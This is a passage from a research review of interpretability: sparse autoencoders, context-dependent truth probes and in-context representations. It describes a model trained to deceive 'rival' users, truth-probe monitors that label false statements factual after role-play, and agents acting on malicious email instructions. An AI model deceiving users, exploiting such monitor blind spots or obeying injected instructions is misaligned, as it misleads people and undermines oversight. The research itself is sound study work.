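A fixed decoder can often easily read polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, so polysemanticity alone doesn't show that a neuron's meaning changes with context. Suppose that a network with two neurons represents "dogs" as (1, 1) and "tax" as (1, −1). The first neuron has the value 1 for both, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart. But half the sum of the neurons' values gives the amount of "dogs", and half the difference gives the amount of "tax". These rules are exact in every context, including a text about a dog licence, where both are present and the vector is (2, 0).

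Superposition is a more crowded arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, state the condition generally: superposition arises when the dimensions that the features need add up to more than the space has. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions point to the corners of a triangle:

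- dogs: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesday: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, a decoder multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

| Features present | Vector | Dogs score | Tax score | Tuesday score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
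| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "present if the score is above 0.25" is correct for seven of the eight possible combinations. It fails when all three features are present, because they cancel and leave the same vector as an empty text. This causes few errors if the three rarely occur together.

Other features do affect the scores. The score for dogs falls from 1 to 0.5 when tax is also present, but it never comes to indicate the absence of dogs, whereas y can switch from indicating truth to indicating falsehood when s changes. The code with y and s has no superposition, since it stores two numbers in two dimensions. So giving a network more neurons, or undoing superposition with a sparse autoencoder, would not by itself make that code readable with a linear probe.

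### One neuron and three convincing labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found one way a single label can be wrong even when it looks well supported. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in the language model BERT and looked for what the sentences had in common. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. Those from a collection of novels were about people pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases.

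Neuron 221 was not unusual. The team examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. At least one pattern appeared in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. The figure for random directions was 82 per cent, similar to that for neurons, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a model uses a direction.

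The datasets partly explain this. Each dataset's activation vectors occupy their own region of activation space, and nearby vectors tend to come from similar sentences. The sentences in a dataset whose vectors lie furthest along any direction are therefore close together, and will resemble each other whatever the direction encodes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished global concepts, whose directions represent them anywhere in the space, from dataset-level concepts, whose directions represent them only in the region where a dataset's sentences lie. As a rough measure, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27.0 per cent of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4 per cent in both.

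A dataset-level direction is a decoder that works in one context and fails in another. Neuron 221 is weaker evidence for such decoders than it looks, because its three labels may all be wrong and the neuron may do the same job throughout. It is still safe to conclude that labels based on one kind of text, including those on a sparse autoencoder's entries, need testing on other kinds.

### What the training objective rewards

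Let $x_t$ be the activation vector at position t in a text (from here on, t is a position). The matrix $D$ holds the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, with one direction per column, and $z_t$ lists how strongly each entry is active at that position. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. In the second part, $R$ is a penalty that grows with the amount of activity, such as the sum of the entries of $z_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

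Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out what this objective assumes about language. Minimising a penalty amounts to looking for the most probable explanation of the data, given some prior belief about which explanations are likely. Here the prior probability of a set of activities is proportional to e raised to the power of minus the total penalty. Because the total is a sum over positions, the probability is a product over positions:

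$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto e^{-\lambda R(z_1)} \times e^{-\lambda R(z_2)} \times \dots \times e^{-\lambda R(z_T)}$$

Probabilities multiply in this way when events are independent, as with separate rolls of a die. The objective therefore assumes that the entries active at one position are independent of those active at the next. It also uses the same factor at every position, and so assumes that the number of active entries follows the same distribution at the beginning of a text as at the end.

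Suppose a paragraph about Harry Potter is ten tokens long. One explanation uses a single "Harry Potter" entry, active on every token with strength 1. Another uses ten different entries, each active on one token with strength 1. Both have a total penalty of 10λ. If they also reconstruct the vectors equally well, the training objective does not favor the single entry, even though a person would prefer it.

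Lubana and colleagues then measured activations in two language models and found that neither assumption holds. They estimated how the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary, changes with position in the text. It rose steadily along the text, so later vectors carry more information than earlier ones. The dimension stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change with position.

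They also tested how much of each vector lies within the space spanned by the vectors before it. With 500 tokens of context, that space captured up to 80 per cent of the variance. Some overlap is expected by chance, because any 500 independent vectors span 500 dimensions, and in a model with 2,304 dimensions they would capture about 22 per cent of a random vector's variance. The calculation also uses the current vector to find the best combination of earlier ones, which is easier than predicting the current vector from the earlier ones alone. When they trained a module to reconstruct activations from context alone, it explained 29 to 40 per cent of the variance, depending on the type of text.

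Activations depend on the past, but this is a finding about which entries are active, and it doesn't show that any entry's meaning changes. If a text stays on the subject of Harry Potter, the "Harry Potter" entry should be active at many positions, and a decoder that reads it correctly at one position could read it correctly at all of them. The growing dimension doesn't show a change in meaning either, since it may mean only that more entries become active.

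The assumptions are also preferences that the data can override. Standard sparse autoencoders learn many entries that stay active over long stretches because the activations contain lasting information. The assumption of equal sparsity is most harmful in designs that require the same number of active entries at every position. A later design, BatchTopK, sets a total for a whole batch of tokens, so some positions can use more entries than others.

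### How a circle breaks into pieces

A limit on active entries can also break up structure within a single concept. Researchers have found that models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Describing a position on a circle takes two coordinates or one angle. A sparse autoencoder can use neither, because it only adds positive amounts of fixed directions.

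Suppose the autoencoder can use only one entry at a time to represent a point on the circle. With four entries, pointing north, south, east and west, it must represent a point 44 degrees north of east with the east entry and a point 46 degrees north of east with the north entry. The two points are almost identical, but they have no active entry in common. Adding entries reduces the error, but two nearby points will still have no active entry in common if they fall on either side of a boundary between entries.

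| Entries around the circle | Arc each entry covers | Largest reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.13 |

Lubana and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the limit on active entries is no greater than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately must give some neighbouring points different sets of active entries. That number of dimensions grows along a text, so a fixed limit that is adequate for the first sentence may be too small for the tenth.

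In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), sparse autoencoders trained on points from a circle divided it among 4, 8 or 24 entries, and their training loss fell slightly as the pieces became smaller. Such divisions could use up the dictionary. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because it used the rest to divide one common curve ever more finely. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues did not settle which case real models resemble.

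Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of sparse autoencoder. None achieved the ideal, in which a small fixed group of entries spans the space containing a curve and their activities act as coordinates along it. The autoencoders spread each curve over many overlapping entries, far more than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the curve for calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

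The curves matter to the model's behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But turning up a single dictionary entry pushes the activation off the curve, which may be one reason steering with individual entries is often unreliable.

The dictionary doesn't mark these entries as parts of one concept, and their directions need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped them by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for scientific uncertainty that nobody had been looking for. They still call the method a workaround, because entries that take part in several concepts make the groups less distinct.

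A fixed decoder can still read a circle of weekdays by measuring the angle. Decoders that must assign a complete meaning to each direction separately have trouble reading it. In the argument against reading networks like programs, a curve counts as a part with a stable meaning, though it is larger than a dictionary entry.

### Dividing each activation into old and new

Lubana and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, builds the influence of context into the tool. It approximates each activation as the sum of two parts:

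$$x_t \approx D z_t^{\text{context}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}$$

An attention module computes the context part from earlier activations, selecting those relevant to the current one. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains, the new part. The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so the context part can use any number of entries. The independence assumption now applies only to information that the context does not supply.

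On Gemma-2-2B, this method explained about as much variance as standard sparse autoencoders, 79 per cent for both on web text. The team then tried it on garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "the old man" as a phrase, then have to start again when they find no verb. The verb is "man", and the sentence means that old people crew the boat.

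The researchers compared the codes for the subject ("the old"), the verb ("man") and the object ("the boat") in 50 such sentences and in 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". A model that reads from left to right processes "man" before "the boat", so they reasoned that it should keep both interpretations open at "man". The relation between the subject and verb codes should then be similar in both kinds of sentence. It was similar in the context part. In the standard autoencoders, the relation differed sharply between the two kinds of sentence, and when the researchers grouped the words by the similarity of their codes, the groups matched the misleading interpretation.

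This suggests, but does not show, that the context part contains the model's own parse. That part is a blend of earlier activations, and blending alone could make the similarity between neighbouring words steadier. The comparison also does not test whether the model uses the information.

Another experiment did include an intervention. The model received a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on an invented network of nine words, so only the context could reveal which words were neighbours. Replacing the context part of the last word with that of another word shifted the model's predictions towards the other word's neighbours for four of the nine words. The same replacement with other codes worked for none of them.

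Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that new information may not be independent from one position to the next either, and that a single attention module may miss some kinds of dependence. In Llama models, the new part sometimes became dominant during training and the context part went unused. In a deep layer, the context part never became dominant. The researchers suggest that the assumptions of standard autoencoders may be better suited to deep layers, where a model is preparing to output one particular token.

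Temporal Feature Analysis is also limited as a way to read a network like a program, because both parts use the same dictionary $D$. It changes the assumption about when entries are active, but still assumes that each entry has the same meaning wherever it is active. If a network stored truth as y in the earlier example, dividing the activation into old and new information would leave y just as ambiguous.

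### Memory in the model and memory in the tool

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) confirmed that standard autoencoders miss lasting information, but disputed the remedy. They trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several competing methods on the same number of tokens.

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Parameters for Gemma-2-2B |
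|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 94% | 73% | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91% | 62% | 1,112 million |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | 93% | 73% | 76 million |

The result for Gemma-2-2B conflicts with the equal performance that Lubana and colleagues reported. The two groups trained their tools differently, and a method with about 15 times as many parameters may need more data than Luo and colleagues gave it. Their other objection, that Temporal Feature Analysis uses too many active entries, is harder to answer. On Gemma-2-2B it used about 3,700 per token, most of them in the context part, while a standard autoencoder uses about 20. A list that long is hardly easier to read than the 2,304 numbers it replaces. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 entries that contributed most, the variance explained fell to 29 per cent.

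Their alternative gives each entry its own memory. If $a_t$ is an entry's new activity at position t, its state $h_t$ is

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda) a_t$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each entry. An entry with λ near 0 follows the current token, while one with λ near 1 changes slowly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also separates high-level information from information about specific tokens, but it assigns entries to these groups in advance. Luo and colleagues instead learned each entry's λ from the data, and found that most entries were fast and a few were very slow.

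They tested the slow entries on a security problem in which an AI agent reads a malicious instruction hidden in an email and acts on it hundreds of tokens later. The researchers fed transcripts of such cases to Gemma-2-2B, trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage, and applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. The accuracy of probes on standard autoencoders and on fast entries fell towards chance, while probes on slow entries kept more of the signal.

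Some of the memory that keeps a probe working 350 tokens later comes from the tool, so the probe's success does not establish that a fixed decoder survives a change of context, or show how much of the signal the model itself retained. With λ at its maximum of 0.999, an entry would keep 70 per cent of its state after 350 tokens even if the model retained nothing of the instruction. In one text made of passages on four subjects, the slow entries' states were more alike within a subject than across subjects by 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was only 0.03 for the same entries' new activities, before the tool accumulated them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that both the tool and the model contribute memory. They also found that pushing the model's activations along the slow entries' directions changed its judgement about whether an attack had occurred.

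The same group found cleaner evidence with standard autoencoders, which have no memory. After an entry became active, later activation vectors continued to point partly along its direction, and this effect lasted longer in real documents than in sentences shuffled together from different documents. Some lasting information therefore stays in a fixed direction, where a fixed decoder can recover it.

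Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, estimated how much lasting dictionary entries contribute to the resemblance between activations and earlier ones. To measure resemblance, they multiplied the activation vectors at two positions coordinate by coordinate, added up the products, and averaged the sums over many texts. The sum is large when the vectors point the same way. In five language models, they selected dictionary entries that stayed active over a stretch of text and removed them from the earlier vectors in that stretch. Removing one lasting entry reduced the resemblance by 3 to 13 per cent, and removing all active entries reduced it by 44 to 68 per cent. Removing an entry that was active only briefly had almost no effect.

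This measure can detect information only if the model keeps it in the same direction. Suppose a model stores the topic of a conversation along (1, 0) at one token and along (0, 1) at the next. The topic has not changed, but the dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, as if they were unrelated. A sparse autoencoder would probably list the topic as two entries, and a probe trained at the first token would miss it at the second. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that nothing forces a model to keep a variable in one direction as the text goes on. They propose comparing their measure with one that also detects links between different directions, which could show how much lasting information is stored in fixed directions and how much in directions that change.

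## Experiments in which representations change meaning within one input

The cases so far mostly compare one kind of text with another. A more demanding test changes only the earlier conversation and keeps the model, the question and the probe the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* and found that the output of a probe for factual answers could reverse within a few exchanges.

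### A probe for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They had another language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. This kept "Yes" and "No" equally often right, so a probe could not succeed by favouring one word. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other questions concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

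The researchers completed every question with both answers and recorded the activation vector at the word "Yes" or "No". The probe therefore scores an answer that the researchers supplied, whether or not the model would have given it. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, on 90 per cent of the generic questions, and summarised its performance with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-}) \right]$$

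Here $\phi(q_i, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q_i$, with higher scores meaning "more factual". The factual answer is $a_i^{+}$ and the non-factual one is $a_i^{-}$.

Suppose the probe scores "No", the correct answer about sound in space, at 3 and "Yes" at −2, so this question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer higher. The margin can also stay the same while the probe starts mislabeling answers. If both original scores rose by 10, the question would still add 5, but the probe would label both answers factual.

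### Opposite day

In the simplest experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to questions held back from training. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed too. Both results also appeared, with more noise, in another model, Qwen3 14B.

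In ordinary use, the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on such data cannot separate these two properties, and Lampinen and colleagues suspected that theirs had picked up the expected behaviour. They therefore trained a new probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the true answers "factual" in both cases. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

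### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The robust probe still reversed in longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In another, which a language model wrote for the experiment, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation. The researchers inserted the text as though it had, then asked their questions at various points.

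In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. This pattern appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, where factuality first became reliably decodable, and continued through the later layers. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, they saw a similar reversal.

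The model's own answers are a separate measurement. The table shows how often Gemma gave the factual answer.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
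| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

On both conversation topics, the probe's labels reversed where the model's answers had become mostly or entirely wrong. Someone using this probe to monitor the chakras conversation would have seen the model's false statements labelled as factual.

Two details qualify the stability of the generic questions. The researchers chose which layer to probe partly by testing generic questions inside the same conversations, which favours layers where the probe still classifies those questions correctly, although the ordering of results was the same across layers. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth-like direction without labels by looking for scores that are consistent across "Yes" and "No". They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of generic questions correctly with no earlier conversation,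 but after a long conversation these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing at that moment, rather than a lasting change in anything like belief. Their best evidence is a scripted debate in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the side speaking changed. In another test, they ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back towards the factual answers but did not become positive.

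Stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversation about consciousness did, so the subject matter alone does not explain the reversal. Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

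Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that truth probes moved much less during role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic people from past eras. With a detailed prompt, the model always identified itself as the character. They then compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that an "aether" transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics the character would have rejected.

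Every method of inducing the roles raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed, relative to its scores for other falsehoods. But the probe still did not score the believed falsehoods like true statements. Even after the team fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, these falsehoods averaged 0.43 on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, only 0.05 higher than in the original model.

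The two studies may disagree because their prompts commit the model to different degrees. In the chakras script, the model appears to have made the strange claims itself over several turns, and the questions are about those claims. A prompt that says "you are Darwin", or a list of biographical facts, commits the model to much less. The placement of the statements is a less likely cause. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues put it in the model's answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it to the model's side of the conversation. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation of the disagreement is a guess.

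Roles may also change how models represent things other than truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona a prompt has induced. It also reports that these differences go along with changes in how well probes and steering work. Role-play explains when a representation changes, but a model playing a god might still store the ordinary facts in another direction.

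### Steering that reverses

The problem extends beyond probes if a direction's effect on behaviour also depends on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction to the activations made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely on chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no earlier conversation.

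The product code $y = t \times s$ from the previous section's truth example would behave like the chakras case. Increasing $y$ moves the decoded value towards "true" when $s$ is +1 and towards "false" when $s$ is −1. Nobody has shown that Gemma uses such a code.

Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect without any change of context. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detects the concept well but pushes behaviour away from it when added. A reversed effect at one point in a conversation is therefore not enough to show that context caused the reversal. The chakras experiment is stronger evidence because it compares the same vector on the same questions with and without the conversation, but it is a single case.

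It also provides little evidence about whether the factuality direction has any causal effect. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they read that direction after the answer, where its causal role is hard to test, and that the steering experiment used different representations at a different position. They also acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and that they have not found the mechanism. The question sets may also be small, since the percentages in the table are consistent with 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras.

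### What the probe may have measured instead

A probe whose output reverses may never have measured factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how this can happen. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the other one. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either one.

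Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it gave false answers to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals, meaning it almost always ranked trials with bit 0 above trials with bit 1. Because the prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the true bit, the same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, and the first probe scored low because its training examples included no rivals.

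Training on opposite-day examples is a similar remedy, because it separates what is true from what the model should say. But someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so the speaker believes the true answer in every training example. What is true and what the speaker believes differ only when the speaker sincerely believes in the power of chakras. The robust probe may therefore have measured the current speaker's beliefs rather than the truth.

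On this interpretation, the decoder is fixed and the label "factual" is wrong. The direction would work like the word "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. This fits the swings during the debate well. It fits less well with the fall in the margin for generic questions after the model criticised its own replies about chakras, although the model still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

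*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers another account of what such directions track, arguing that probes and steering vectors reflect which answer is likely under the model. The paper tests this by subtracting the vectors for wrong answers from those for correct ones, separately for questions where the model favored the correct answer and questions where it favored the wrong one. The two resulting steering vectors pointed in opposing directions in the projection examined, even though both were computed as "correct minus wrong".

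A truth probe should sometimes respond to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models premises about a picture and tested statements such as "The children are wet", which is more likely after the premise "Four children are playing in some water". The probes generally responded to such premises, but they often also responded to unrelated premises and strings of random characters, so "true given the context" is not an accurate label either. The researchers also moved a premise's representation along the probe's direction, and the results suggest that this affects how the model judges the statement that follows.

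Finding the right label matters to researchers trying to read a network. The robust probe passed tests on new questions and in a second context designed to catch one known confusion, but it failed in a third context. A fixed decoder for the speaker's view would be useful to researchers, but they could not use it to determine whether the speaker is right.

### Words that take on a new arrangement

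In the conversations, "Yes" and "No" kept their meanings while their truth was in question. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), changed how words relate to each other. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a sequence by a random walk between neighbouring words and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. To continue the sequence correctly, the model had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

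The researchers averaged each word's recent activation vectors and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. As the walk grew longer, the 16 averages formed a grid that matched the hidden one. A ring of words gave a similar result. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

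To measure the match without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Take a chain of three words, apple – sand – math, and suppose each vector has only one entry.

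| Arrangement | Apple | Sand | Math | Apple–sand, squared | Sand–math, squared | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The energy is twice the sum of the squared distances because the formula counts each pair in both orders. An energy of zero can mean that the words have become indistinguishable, as in the last row. One remedy is to divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words. That sum is 12 in the first two rows, so the normalised energy falls from 0.83 to 0.33. In the last row the sum is zero, so the normalised energy is undefined.

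In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the new arrangement allows the model to do the task. They also tried to move a word to another place on the ring by changing its first two principal components to match those of the word there. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new place in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent without the change. Changing three components raised this to 77 per cent. They describe this causal evidence as strong but incomplete.

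### Is the new arrangement a by-product?

The post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the grid result and offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit consists of attention heads that together apply one rule: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. Every step in a random walk leads to a neighbour, so this rule always gives a valid answer without a map of the grid.

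The post tests the account by switching off attention heads. The circuit's "previous-token heads" copy information about each word to the position after it, and its "induction heads" use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the input.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy, approximate | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | clear |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 | still there |
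| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left accuracy at about 0.85. Since the grid can remain when accuracy falls sharply, the grid alone is not enough to do the task.

Previous-token heads could also create the grid as a side effect. They mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always its neighbour on the grid. A simulation in the post starts with 16 random vectors and adds to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors, and this single step produces a clear grid.

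Mixing changes the simulation's plot completely, but each word's original direction remains a component of its mixed vector, so a fixed decoder can still identify the word. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose each has length 1, and a decoder measures how far a mixed vector points along the original direction for "apple". The result is about 1 for "apple" itself and about 0 for words that are not its neighbours. For a neighbour it is at most about 0.5, because a word in the corner has two neighbours and "apple" supplies half of their average. A decoder with a threshold of 0.75 would therefore identify every word correctly both before and after the mixing.

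Real attention heads transform what they copy, so Llama may not be this simple. The post also acknowledges that previous-token heads work from the beginning of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. The intervention by Park and colleagues does not settle the matter, because in the simulation the axes of the grid are mixtures of word vectors, so moving "apple" along them also makes it resemble the word at the new place.

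*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the new arrangement in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, but the models could make little use of it. They continued a walk well when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The arrangement was equally good in both cases.

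In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from examples. On a four-by-four grid they reached about 40 per cent accuracy. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' representations also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the earlier walk, so the same word's representation took on the new arrangement and then partly lost it within a single input.

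### The old code beside the new one

A new representation may form alongside an old one. Park and colleagues found this with the days of the week, which the model already represents in circular order. They shuffled the days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components kept the ordinary order, while the new order appeared in the third and fourth. As examples accumulated, the model's predictions shifted from the ordinary order to the new one.

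A decoder for the ordinary order of the week would have kept working throughout, but it would have missed the information that the model's predictions had come to depend on. It is less clear whether one fixed decoder could read the new order, because the researchers computed the components from activations in this particular context, and the model might represent another shuffle along different directions.

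A model can also represent two new structures at once. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) mixed random walks from two competing graphs and found that the model represented both graphs in perpendicular sets of directions. Copying late-layer activations from one run to another transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. They conclude that the model infers some structure in addition to using induction circuits, so the by-product account looks incomplete.

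Much of the evidence about truth comes from directions that change with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the vectors separating true from false completions with and without an accompanying text. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers, but never the same. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the vectors more than texts that agreed with it.

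However, different directions can share a decoder, as Vicidomini's results for affirmative and negated statements showed. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) may be another example. The researchers trained a separate probe for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that the direction shifted steadily. They then trained one probe on all the turns together to get a direction they could use throughout.

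Retraining a probe for each context can also make a stable representation look changeable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. With one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 for truth on rival trials, while a probe trained under another wording scored 0.986 on the same trials without retraining. Both had been perfect on allies. Retraining can hide a real change too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" output in all three cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the factual signal survives. But because each instruction had its own probe, the rule for reading the signal could have changed. Some sparse autoencoder entries did reverse under the deceptive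 instruction.

Some representations seem to keep the same meaning throughout an input. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that the directions relevant to its task stayed stable over a dialogue, and that four persona attributes showed no consistent change from turn to turn. One Llama model slightly exceeded the limit on change that the researchers had set in advance.

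The secret-bit game gives the best evidence that a richer fixed decoder can succeed where a narrow one reverses, but this evidence has two limits. First, the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. When Jayabahu instead made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282 for the reward-trained Gemma, while new probes reached 1.000. Second, a probe can read the bit even if the model doesn't use it. Adding the successful probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful at the strengths and layers tested.

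Lampinen and colleagues did not report whether another fixed probe could still recover the factual answers after the chakras conversation. Reversing the probe's output would correct its answers to the chakra questions but make its answers to the generic ones wrong, so a working decoder would need to distinguish the questions that the role affects. Training a new probe on 18 questions would not settle this, because a linear rule over thousands of entries can fit almost any 18 labels. A fair test would be to train one probe across many such conversations and test it on topics and roles absent from its training data.

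## Symbol structures recovered from neural vectors

Nobody could state the rule by which the chakras conversation changed the meaning of the factuality direction. But researchers have found a one-line rule for the effect of a more ordinary kind of context, a word's position in a sentence or list. This rule is the best evidence against premise 2 of the argument against reading networks like programs, the premise that network representations have no parts with stable meanings under any usable decoder.

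### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding one vector, e, for each word. Then

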